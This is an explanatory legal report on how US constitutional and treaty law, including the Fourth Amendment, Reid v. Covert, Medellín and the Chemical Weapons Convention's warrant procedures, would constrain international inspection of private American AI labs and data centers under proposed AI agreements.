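# Constitutional and legal obstacles to international inspection of private AI companies in the United States

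## What inspectors would ask to see, and which American laws apply

International inspection of AI companies is a proposed way to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence. Inspectors from a foreign government or an international body would visit the offices, laboratories, and data centers where companies develop and run AI systems. No such agreement is in force, but several groups have sketched the inspection rules that one would need. They usually expect the United States and China to take part, since most of the leading developers are there.

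In the United States, the AI developers that would be inspected are private companies, and private firms also own most of the data centers. Inspection therefore raises constitutional problems as well as diplomatic ones. The federal government can open a missile base to foreign inspectors because it owns the base, but it does not own an AI company's offices. How much this matters depends on what the inspectors want to see, and the proposals range from counting hardware to reading staff messages.

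### Counting chips at declared data centers

Developers train a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, on thousands of specialized chips working together. A government that knows where a rival's chips are, and can confirm that they stay there, has a fair idea of who could be training such a model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart 2024) describes how inspectors might verify a count of AI chips. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that favors an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Each country would report its AI data centers, count the chips inside and keep a registry. Inspectors would then visit and check that a random sample of the registered chips is present. They would not need to open every rack, because if one chip in twenty were missing,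 a random sample of 60 would find at least one missing about 95 percent of the time. Where visits would be too rare to catch chips being moved between them, the paper adds cameras and perimeter controls.

Counting chips shows where they are but not what they compute. To check that, Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators log their chips' work and that a verifier re-run part of it in a data center both sides trust. Chips that securely reported their own location would make some of these visits unnecessary, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that this technology was at least two years away. They stressed that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. The legal problem therefore exists partly because the hardware is immature.

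*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the idea into a draft treaty that covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a data-center chip from Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three eight-chip servers in one building would qualify, so the treaty would cover many businesses that have never trained a frontier model. Within 120 days, each country would gather these clusters into declared sites and file a register of their location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days.

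Large data centers could stay in place and privately owned, but smaller clusters might have to move into bigger facilities. For moves in the United States, Scher and colleagues point to the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, under which the government may take private property for public use if it pays just compensation.

The draft would also require continuous verification of what the chips are doing, by resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, or a mix of these. It would ban the largest training runs. For medium-sized runs, between 10^22 and 10^24 arithmetic operations, the authorities would receive the training code and supervised access to the data, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not carry away data or storage devices. But they would have to read the company's code to approve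 a run, whereas counting chips takes only a walk through the hall and a list of serial numbers.

Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for a permanent presence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate without federal meat inspectors. Those inspectors are federal employees in industries that Congress has regulated for decades. A Chinese auditor in an AI data center would not be a federal employee, and the AI industry has no such history of regulation.

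### Challenge inspections of suspected sites

A country that meant to cheat would leave its secret site off the register. Scher and colleagues therefore provide for challenge inspections, which a country can request at another country's declared or undeclared sites if it suspects a violation. They modeled these inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

Under the draft agreement, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would consider credible information about dangerous AI activity and decide by consensus whether to inspect. The host country would then have 24 hours to grant access, and during that time officials from a party to the agreement could inspect people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the host and the country that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. No country would receive more than 20 such inspections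 a year unless the council changed the limit.

The consensus rule lets the US government, but not the company that owns the building, veto any challenge inspection on American soil, and 24 hours leaves little time for a court hearing. The company might also worry about who will see its information. Under the draft, inspectors may pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement, but the coalition's technical body must share everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, with the American and Chinese governments.

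In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari doubt that governments would use a right to accuse. They argue that formal challenge inspections have gone unused when the violator had a great-power patron. They would rely mainly on remote monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, with visits as a backstop, and would let anomalies in the data trigger a challenge automatically. That might send fewer people into fewer buildings, but the case for entering a particular building could then rest on a software alert.

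Andersson Sundén and colleagues also looked at who does the inspecting, using a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In two-country treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution about 47 percent of the time. The sample is small, and they themselves want a new multilateral inspectorate. But on that record, a deal between Washington and Beijing alone would probably bring Chinese officials into American buildings rather than neutral civil servants.

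### Whole-lab inspection

The most intrusive proposal is whole-lab inspection, described in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026). American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier AI companies, with broad physical access to offices and data centers. They would also have read-only access to corporate communications, work logs, code repositories and compute telemetry (the running record of what the chips are doing). They could question employees about their work and direct AI agents, including the company's own, to search the files for possible violations.

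Inspectors would need such broad access because of the rules they would enforce. Counting chips would reveal little about whether a company is using its AI systems to design their successors, or which skills it is trying to improve through post-training, which refines a model after its initial training. AI Frontiers argues that governments should be able to limit both. Inspectors would check whether the jobs using the most computing power were research into new capabilities, and they could cap how long AI agents work without supervision.

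MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, includes a narrower version of whole-lab inspection. The draft would let the United States and China interview researchers and place auditors in selected high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories. Whole-lab inspection would cover frontier companies while they are still developing new models.

AI Frontiers argues that the plan needs no new technology, because AI companies already log nearly everything, and that the companies would lose few secrets, because foreign spies can steal them anyway. Both points may be right, but neither settles the legal question. A company still has a right to keep its papers private even if someone could steal them.

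The commentary's historical comparison has a similar gap. American and Soviet inspectors entered each other's bases to count warheads, but governments owned both the bases and the warheads. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer parallel. For thirteen years, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors monitored a Hercules company plant in Utah. Whole-lab inspectors would start inside the site, whereas Scher and colleagues note that the treaty's monitors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving the site but could not enter it.

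### What the Fourth Amendment protects

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches and seizures. Its text names "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and the Supreme Court has long applied it to businesses as well as homes. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant.

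Four terms recur in this area of law:

- A search is a government intrusion on private property, or on something a person reasonably expects to keep private, in order to find information.
- Probable cause means facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that a particular place holds evidence of a crime.
- A criminal search warrant is a judge's permission to search a specified place on the strength of probable cause.
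- An administrative warrant is a judge's permission for a regulatory inspection, which rests on reasonable, neutral standards for choosing the site and requires no suspicion of a crime.

An inspector needs no warrant if the owner consents. Courts also allow some inspections without consent or a warrant in closely regulated industries, where regulation is so extensive that owners can expect little privacy from inspectors.

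All three kinds of AI inspection would involve searches in this sense. Counting chips means entering private premises, reading messages and code means going through papers, and stopping vehicles outside a suspected site involves persons and effects. The amendment restrains the government, not private parties or foreign states acting on their own. But if federal law compels a company to admit a foreign inspector, the inspector is relying on the American government's power, and a court would very probably apply the amendment to the visit.

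### Why an agreement cannot set the Constitution aside

The United States might promise another country more access than the Fourth Amendment allows. *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a murder case, addressed this kind of conflict between international agreements and the Constitution. Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, in Britain, and a Mrs. Smith had killed her husband in Japan. Military courts tried both women without the jury that the Constitution guarantees in civilian trials. The government argued that the statute authorizing these trials carried out its agreements with Britain and Japan. The Supreme Court sided with the government in 1956, then reheard the matter and ruled for the women six to two, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Reid v. Covert*.

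Justice Black rejected the government's argument because an agreement with a foreign nation cannot free Congress, or any other branch, from the restraints of the Constitution, an answer he called "obvious and decisive." The government could point to the Supremacy Clause, which makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land but requires only statutes to be made "in pursuance" of the Constitution. Black explained that the framers chose this wording to preserve treaties made before the Constitution existed, above all the peace treaties that ended the Revolutionary War. Reading the clause to exempt treaties from these limits, he reasoned, would let the president and the Senate amend the Constitution by treaty. He added that since a later statute can override a treaty, it would be very odd if a treaty could ignore limits that bind the statute. He applied the same reasoning to executive agreements,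 which rank no higher than treaties.

Only three other justices joined Black's opinion, so it lacked a majority. Justices Frankfurter and Harlan agreed with the result on narrower grounds, limited to capital trials of civilians in peacetime. But their disagreement with Black was about how far constitutional rights protect Americans abroad, and nobody doubts that the Fourth Amendment applies in California. Black quoted an 1890 decision that had already stated the rule, and Justia's *Constitutional Limitations on the Treaty Power* notes that the Court has stated it numerous times.

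A defender of broad treaty powers would cite *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which the Court upheld a statute protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty. Justice Black answered in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that the bird treaty had raised a dispute over powers reserved to the states and had not contradicted any specific provision of the Constitution. On that reasoning, *Holland* would not support a treaty that allowed unreasonable searches of a company's offices, because the Fourth Amendment specifically forbids them.

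### Why an agreement usually needs a statute

An international agreement can be constitutional and still give an inspector no right to enter. The leading modern case is *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, argued that nobody had told him of his treaty right to have his consulate informed of his detention. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that he and 50 other named Mexicans were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reviewed. President George W. Bush then declared that state courts would give effect to the ruling. The Texas court refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal.

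A treaty may bind the United States internationally, but it becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention to be "self-executing" (enforceable by courts without a further act of Congress) and the country ratifies it on that basis. The Supreme Court majority stated this rule in *Medellín v. Texas*, in a sentence highlighted in Brooklyn Law School's *Treaty Research Guide*. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the decisions of the International Court of Justice. The majority read this as a promise of future action by the political branches, not as an instruction to judges.

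The majority held that Congress, not the president, has the power to turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law, but that the president may use other lawful means to comply with the treaty. For AI inspections, those might include asking companies to consent.

MIRI's draft would probably need a statute under this test. It requires the nation where a suspected site lies to grant access within 24 hours, so the duty falls on the United States, not the company. It also requires each country to enact or amend laws so that it can punish forbidden research. Negotiators could try to write a self-executing agreement instead, but the Fourth Amendment would apply to that too.

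### Three questions for every inspection

Any inspection of a private American AI site must therefore meet three legal requirements. First, the president must have made the agreement in a form the Constitution permits, whether with the Senate's consent, with the approval of both houses of Congress or, for some subjects, alone. Second, a statute must authorize the entry, as one does for chemical plants, and specify who may enter and what they may examine. Third, the entry must be reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, because the owner consents, a judge has issued the right kind of warrant, or an exception applies. The federal government could meet the first two requirements once, before any inspector arrives, but the third applies anew to each visit.

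## Choosing the form of the agreement: treaty, act of Congress or executive agreement

Article II of the Constitution allows the president to make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present consent. This is the only way to make an international agreement that the Constitution describes, but presidents also use three other forms. A congressional-executive agreement is based on ordinary legislation passed by both houses of Congress. A sole executive agreement binds the country on the president's authority alone. A non-binding commitment is a political promise that creates no obligation under international law.

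| Form | Who must approve it | Votes needed | How a later president can leave | Can it authorize entry to private property? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The Senate | Two-thirds of senators present (67 of 100) | By giving the notice that the treaty requires, in practice without a Senate vote | Usually only with a separate statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses | A majority in each, and usually 60 senators to end debate | By giving notice, unless Congress forbids it; the statute stays until Congress repeals it | Yes, if the act provides for it |
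| Sole executive agreement | The president | None | By giving any notice that the agreement requires | No |
| Non-binding commitment | The president | None | At any time | No |

The forms that are easiest to make are therefore the ones that cannot open a company's door.

### Finding 67 senators

With all 100 senators present, 67 must consent to a treaty, so 34 can block it. Absences lower the threshold. Only 97 senators voted on New START, a 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, so 65 votes would have been enough.

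The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor. In 1997 it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which sends international inspectors into private chemical plants, by 74 to 26, with 29 Republicans in favor. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have banned all nuclear explosions, failed in 1999 by 48 to 51, with one senator voting "present" and only four Republicans in favor.

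Democrats will hold the next Senate by 56 seats to 44, counting two independents who caucus with them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Peltola Flips Alaska Senate Seat, Giving Democrats 56-44 Majority* (2026). If they all voted for an AI treaty, it would still need 11 Republicans to reach the required two-thirds. New START won two-thirds of the Senate, but the test ban did not. Party totals may be a poor guide, however, because President Trump would be asking for the Republican votes. A Republican administration, that of the first President Bush, also signed the CWC, and a Democratic president then asked the Senate to approve it.

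In September 2026, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and 16 other senators urged Trump to negotiate formal AI guardrails with China, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Those 17 senators are 50 short of the 67 needed to approve a treaty if every senator votes, and they signed without an agreement text to review. They also asked for "technological verification", which could mean monitoring devices and no foreign inspectors, so a senator who signed the letter could still vote against whole-lab inspection.

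Even 67 Senate votes for a treaty would probably not be enough to allow inspections. Unless the treaty were self-executing, Congress would also have to pass implementing legislation, which needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

A later president could withdraw from an inspection treaty without the Senate's consent. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump withdrew it from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether a president may do this alone. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), it dismissed a challenge to President Carter's termination of a defense treaty with Taiwan without deciding the question.

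Congress can try to make it harder for a president to withdraw from an agreement. It did so for NATO by requiring either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress before the president may withdraw ("Limitation on withdrawal," govinfo). Congress could place a similar limit on withdrawal from an AI agreement, though a president might dispute its constitutionality.

### Using an act of Congress instead

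A congressional-executive agreement needs a majority vote in both houses rather than the two-thirds vote in the Senate that a treaty requires. In the new Senate, all the Democrats and four Republicans could provide the 60 votes needed to end debate. The same act could also set the warrant procedure, punish companies that refuse inspection and authorize inspectors to enter private sites.

Congress could also agree in advance to limit debate, as it has for trade agreements, so that the final bill would need only a simple majority in the Senate. But the law setting up that fast track would itself need 60 votes.

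The best arms-control precedent for using an act of Congress is the SALT I interim agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 to limit their missile launchers for five years. President Nixon sent it to both houses of Congress instead of asking the Senate to approve it as a treaty, and they approved it by joint resolution that September.

SALT I shows that Congress can approve limits on major weapons by ordinary legislation. It is weaker evidence that this route can get an unpopular agreement through the Senate, because senators approved it 88 to 2, enough to have passed it as a treaty. It also did not involve inspectors in private buildings, since each side checked the other's launchers by satellite.

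Some constitutional scholars object that if a majority of both houses can approve any agreement, the two-thirds rule for treaties means nothing. They pressed this argument against the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which Congress approved by ordinary legislation in 1993. In 2001 a federal appeals court declined to decide whether NAFTA had to be a treaty, holding that this was a political question, not one for judges. When approving several arms treaties, the Senate declared that it would accept militarily significant arms limits only in treaty form. Such a declaration does not stop Congress from approving those limits by ordinary legislation, but it gives reluctant senators a reason to vote no.

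The objection is somewhat weaker for AI inspections because they need a statute in any case. The House would have to vote on the entry powers even if the Senate had approved a treaty by 67 votes.

### What a president can do alone

A sole executive agreement would be much faster, and presidents have long experience of making them. Molly Nixon (2026) points out in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, that treaties cover a shrinking share of American promises to other countries. If two governments believed that AI developers were months from a dangerous threshold, a president might reasonably prefer to sign an executive agreement rather than campaign for Senate votes.

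The scope of the president's power to make executive agreements under Article II alone is uncertain. Article II does not mention executive agreements, and courts have only partly explained the president's authority to make them, according to *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a paper from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress. The Supreme Court has upheld agreements that settled financial claims against foreign governments. According to CRS, the State Department has gone further, relying on Article II alone for a security agreement with Ukraine, an investment fund for Ukraine's reconstruction and an agreement on the status of American forces in Ecuador.

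None of these agreements sent foreign officials into private American offices. A president would need power over property at home to do that, and *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is a serious obstacle. President Truman had ordered the seizure of most of the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. An order to admit inspectors is less drastic than a seizure, but it would also impose a duty on private owners that is not in any statute.

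The Supreme Court has let presidents change private rights through claims settlements, which ended Americans' lawsuits against foreign governments. A defender of presidential power could cite those settlements as precedent for inspections, but the Court relied on a long practice of claims settlement that Congress had accepted, and there is no such practice of sending foreign inspectors into private companies. The majority in *Medellín* also treated the claims cases as a narrow group. A sole executive agreement could commit the government to open its own sites and to ask companies for consent, but it could not compel a company that refused.

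As a middle course, a president can make an executive agreement under an earlier treaty or statute that provides for one. In the 1950s the Supreme Court upheld an agreement with Japan on criminal trials of American troops, partly because a Senate-approved security treaty provided for such agreements. CRS notes that the Senate knew about the planned agreement before it consented to the treaty, and that the Court might otherwise have ruled differently. For AI, Congress could approve the inspection system once and let the president agree on later details, such as how many chips make a data center subject to inspection. Congress would have to define clearly which details it was leaving to the president, or companies would challenge each change.

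### Whether AI limits count as arms limits

Congress has also restricted what the president may promise about weapons. Section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the US Code bars anyone from acting under a statute to oblige the United States to limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner", except by treaty or further legislation. A version of this rule was already law in 1972, when SALT I went to both houses of Congress.

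Either a treaty or an act of Congress satisfies the rule, so it restricts only agreements that a president makes without either. Whether it applies to an AI agreement depends mainly on the meaning of "armaments". fedlexgraph's *Arms Control and Disarmament* gives the neighboring definition of arms control, which includes inspection and verification but applies to "armed forces and armaments of all kinds". That wording does not easily cover a commercial chatbot. It more easily covers a model that plans military operations or finds weaknesses in an enemy's computers, but the same frontier model might be used for all three purposes.

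The content of the agreement would matter too. A deal that only required counting chips would not limit anything. But Scher and colleagues' draft would ban the largest training runs, and if that ban covered the Pentagon's runs, it would be hard to call militarily insignificant.

A president's lawyers could also argue that the rule does not restrict an agreement resting on the Constitution alone, because the text covers action under "this chapter or any other Act". That reading would give the rule little effect, since a president could avoid it by not citing a statute. Even if the argument succeeded, it would save only the agreement between governments and would not authorize anyone to enter a building.

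### The Defense Production Act

A president who wanted to avoid a new vote in Congress might look for the power to inspect in an existing statute. The most promising is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Section 705 allows the president to demand information, take sworn testimony and inspect a person's books, records, and "premises or property". President Biden used the Act in an October 2023 executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

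It is unclear whether section 705 is in force. In 2018 Congress set most of the Act, including this section, to expire on September 30, 2025 unless it passed an extension. But section 705 gives the president its powers while the Act is in effect and for two years afterward. On that wording, the inspection power lasts until at least September 30, 2027, even without an extension. A company could argue that section 705 expired with the other expiring sections, since the two provisions imply different end dates.

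Even if the power survives, it is a poor fit for international inspections. The president may use it only as needed to administer or enforce the Defense Production Act. Commerce Department officials could plausibly study the AI industry's capacity to serve national defense, and might visit a data center to do it, but checking compliance with a promise to China is a different purpose.

The section also bars officials from disclosing information that a company asks the government to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defense. Scher and colleagues' draft would require inspection results to reach the Chinese government, so a president would have to make that determination about an American company's secrets. The section could help federal officials build a domestic register of chips, but it does not mention foreign inspectors and is doubtful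 authority for bringing them in.

### Telling Congress afterward

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 still applies to agreements that bypass the Senate. It requires the State Department to send Congress the text of new international agreements each month and explain the legal authority for each. A 2022 amendment also requires the department to report non-binding commitments that could significantly affect foreign policy, or that a leader of either foreign affairs committee asks about in writing.

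Under the State Department's regulation, officials judge a commitment's significance partly by whether it affects the rights of people in the United States or would require a change in the law. A promise to allow AI inspections would meet both tests. But the Act exempts non-binding commitments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. This leaves a large gap. Molly Nixon reports that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit.

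The Act gives Congress information but no vote, and compliance has been poor. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nearly a third of 311 unclassified agreements and commitments reached Congress late between October 2023 and March 2025. Molly Nixon describes one that arrived almost five months after it was concluded. Congress has twice denied money for agreements that the executive branch had not reported, but the restriction ended as soon as Congress received the text. The reporting rules might give opponents of an AI deal early warning, but the rules would not block the deal.

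### The American and Chinese commitments of 2026

The United States and China made their first AI commitments of 2026 at a summit in Washington in September. They set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that each government issued its own statement. The American statement uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one says AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

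These are best classified as non-binding commitments. An agreement binds under international law if the governments intend to create legal obligations, and two separate statements in different terms are weak evidence of that intent. The commitments also have little substance. The two sides promised to exchange views, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

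The channel could still take a binding form later. The United States and the Soviet Union created their 1963 hotline through a memorandum that the US government treats as an executive agreement. A president could establish this channel the same way without Congress, because a communications line requires nothing of private companies.

In November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. As described, these too are political promises and give inspectors no right of entry.

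Such promises can end quickly. American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not survive the change of administration, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. Companies would have little reason to build inspection rooms and hire escorts for a commitment that might end with the next election.

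### From signature to first inspection

The United States has twice used the slow route of Senate consent followed by a separate statute to let international inspectors into private industry. It did so for the CWC and for the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to nuclear-related sites.

| Step | CWC | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| United States signs | January 1993 | June 1998 |
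| Senate consents | April 1997 | March 2004 |
| Congress passes the implementing statute | October 1998 | December 2006 |
| Agreement takes effect for the United States | April 1997 | January 2009 |
| Inspectors can enter private sites | May 2000 (first industry inspections) | January 2009 at the earliest |

The CWC took more than seven years from signature to the first inspection of a private American plant. The Senate voted four years after signature. The implementing bill then stalled because Congress had attached it to sanctions over Iran's missile program, and President Clinton vetoed the package in June 1998. Congress passed the statute that October, and agencies spent more than a year writing regulations. International inspectors had been visiting the government's own chemical weapons sites since 1997, before the statute passed.

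The government put domestic law in place before the Additional Protocol took effect. According to govinfo's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, Congress passed the statute in December 2006, and in February 2008 President Bush issued the order that let the Commerce Department obtain warrants. The protocol took effect eleven months later, more than ten years after it was signed. This sequence avoided the three-year gap that occurred under the CWC, when the United States belonged to the convention but did not admit inspectors to its chemical plants.

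An AI agreement might not take as long as either of these. The United States joined the Additional Protocol voluntarily, to encourage other countries, and could exclude sites of direct national security significance, so Congress had little reason to hurry. Congress approved SALT I about four months after it was signed, though that agreement needed no rules for private property.

A single act that approved the agreement and authorized entry would remove the gap between the Senate's consent and the implementing statute, which lasted 18 months for the CWC and almost three years for the Additional Protocol. Agencies would still have to write rules and companies to prepare their declarations, which took another year and a half for the CWC and two years for the protocol. The 120-day registration deadline in Scher and colleagues' draft would leave little time for this work.

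## How inspectors enter private chemical and nuclear sites

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, a company may refuse to let international inspectors into its chemical plant, and the government must then get a warrant from a judge to let them in. Congress passed a similar law for nuclear-related sites in 2006.

### A routine inspection that the owner refuses

Suppose a Texas company makes a chemical that has ordinary industrial uses but could also go into a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) lists such chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those closest to finished weapons, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. The company makes a Schedule 3 chemical, so it has declared its plant to the government. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which employs the inspectors, selects the plant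 and notifies the United States.

When the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gives notice of an inspection, federal officials must notify the company in writing within six hours, or as soon as they can after that. Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the notice to include what the OPCW has supplied about the type of inspection, the basis for choosing the plant, the dates, and the inspectors' names and titles.

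The company then has four hours to agree, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). It may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If it does, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that hosts the inspectors, seeks an administrative warrant from a federal judge. The judge hears only the government, not the company, unless the government asks otherwise.

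For a Schedule 3 plant, the U.S. Code requires an affidavit showing that:

- the convention is in force for the United States, and the plant must report data and is open to routine inspection;
- the purpose is to check that the plant's activities match its declarations;
- the OPCW chose the plant at random, giving weight to geographical spread and to what it knows about the declared sites;
- the visit will stay within the annual caps and the convention's time limits.

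The affidavit must also list the areas, items and documents to search, the earliest time the inspection can start and the latest it can end. If the affidavit includes all the required information, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant. The warrant repeats this information and names the inspectors and their federal escorts, if known.

For a routine inspection of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant, the government must show that the plant has had no more than one other routine inspection that calendar year, so each plant can receive at most two a year. The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), testimony by department lawyer Richard Shiffrin to a Senate subcommittee, gives the same limit. An inspection of a Schedule 3 plant also may not bring the number of routine inspections in the country above 20 a year. Schedule 1 plants have no fixed cap,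 and the number of inspections depends on the risk each plant poses.

### What the inspectors may see and take away

An FBI agent must accompany the inspectors. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) may not accompany them, which reassures a company that the visit will not turn into a pollution or safety inspection. Unless the warrant sets narrower limits, the inspectors may examine anything on the premises relevant to compliance, including records, equipment and vehicles.

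The U.S. Code excludes research, patent, pricing and personnel data, among other information, from inspection "unless required by the Convention". Inspectors on a routine visit to a chemical plant mostly compare production with declarations, so they seldom have much reason to examine research records. If the convention did require them to see those records, the exclusion would not protect the company.

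The rule on samples has no such qualification. The company decides whether its own staff, the inspectors or someone else present takes a sample, and no sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States.

Under the U.S. Code, the president, unlike the company, may deny a request to inspect any facility if the inspection might threaten national security. The president may also object to individual inspectors, and no court may review the objection. Denying an inspection outright arguably goes beyond what the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. For challenge inspections, the convention lets a host country protect national security through "managed access", such as covering equipment or limiting who enters a room.

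### Refusing consent and refusing a warrant

The Act makes it unlawful to willfully refuse entry to an inspection, but only if the inspection is "authorized by this chapter". The Act does not authorize an inspection without consent or a warrant, so a company can refuse the first request without giving a reason and commit no offense. Once a judge has issued a warrant, a manager who willfully refuses entry breaks the law.

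An earlier bill would have put more pressure on owners to admit inspectors. It allowed fines of up to $50,000 for refusing an inspection and counted each day of refusal as a separate violation, according to *Challenging Challenge Inspections* (Hersey and Ventura, 1998). It also required judges to issue warrants for challenge inspections based on little more than a statement that the convention was in force and that the government had followed its procedures.

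### Why a judge can issue a warrant without suspicion

Congress based the administrative warrant on a line of Supreme Court cases about more ordinary inspections. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), San Francisco had charged a man with refusing to let housing inspectors into his apartment without a warrant. The Court held that he had a right to insist on a warrant, but that the city could get one without evidence about his particular apartment if it had reasonable standards for deciding which buildings to inspect.

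The Court reasoned that a housing inspection looks for conditions to correct, not evidence of a crime, and that a city can hardly enforce a housing code if it first needs grounds to suspect each landlord. It therefore weighed the public need for the inspection against the intrusion. It decided *See v. City of Seattle*, the warehouse case, on the same day and for the same reasons.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), an Idaho electrical and plumbing company refused to admit an OSHA inspector who had no warrant. Congress had authorized such inspections, but the Supreme Court ruled for the company. The Court still allowed OSHA to get a warrant by showing that it had chosen the business under reasonable, neutral standards.

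The affidavit for a chemical plant follows this pattern closely. Random selection serves the same purpose as the suspicion requirement in a criminal case, since it stops officials from singling out a company they dislike. The company has also declared its plant and knows that visits are possible. *Camara* and *Barlow's* strongly support the constitutionality of the scheme's routine inspections.

### A challenge inspection

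A challenge inspection under the CWC starts when one country accuses another in a request to the OPCW. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote. The OPCW must warn the United States at least 12 hours before the team lands. Inspectors can soon begin watching the exits, but as Hersey and Ventura explain, the host country has 108 hours after they arrive to let them inside.

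BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* gives the owner four hours to agree to or refuse a challenge inspection, as with a routine one. If the owner refuses, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal search warrant. The judge must see any evidence or reasons that the accusing country gave, and must find probable cause to believe that someone has violated or is violating the Act. The inspection may last up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

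Shiffrin testified for the Justice Department in 1996 that an administrative warrant would be enough for a challenge inspection at a declared plant, because the owner was already in a regulated industry and on notice. Only undeclared sites might need a criminal warrant. The Senate wanted more protection, so it attached a condition on searches when it consented to the convention in 1997. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, certified that the government would get a criminal warrant for any challenge inspection that an owner refused, and the 1998 Act made this requirement law. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* attributes the warrant rules to a compromise with two Republican senators, Trent Lott and Jesse Helms.

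Congress chose to require a criminal warrant for declared plants, and the Constitution may not demand one. A later Congress could choose differently for another industry, though it would have to defend the weaker administrative warrant in court. It would have much less freedom to do so for undeclared sites, since the Justice Department itself doubted that an administrative warrant would be enough for them.

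The practical difficulty is giving the judge enough evidence for a warrant. The accusing country may have learned of the site from a spy or an intercepted message, and Hersey and Ventura doubted that it would reveal such a source to satisfy an American judge. Without that evidence, the judge might have to refuse the warrant even if the accusation was true. No country asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure went untested during that time.

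### The treaty's constitutional clause

The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves room for a judge to refuse an inspection. Paragraph 41 in Part X of its Verification Annex requires a country facing a challenge inspection to allow the greatest degree of access, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" concerning property rights or searches and seizures. The Justice Department concluded that if the Fourth Amendment blocked an inspection, the United States would still comply fully with the convention.

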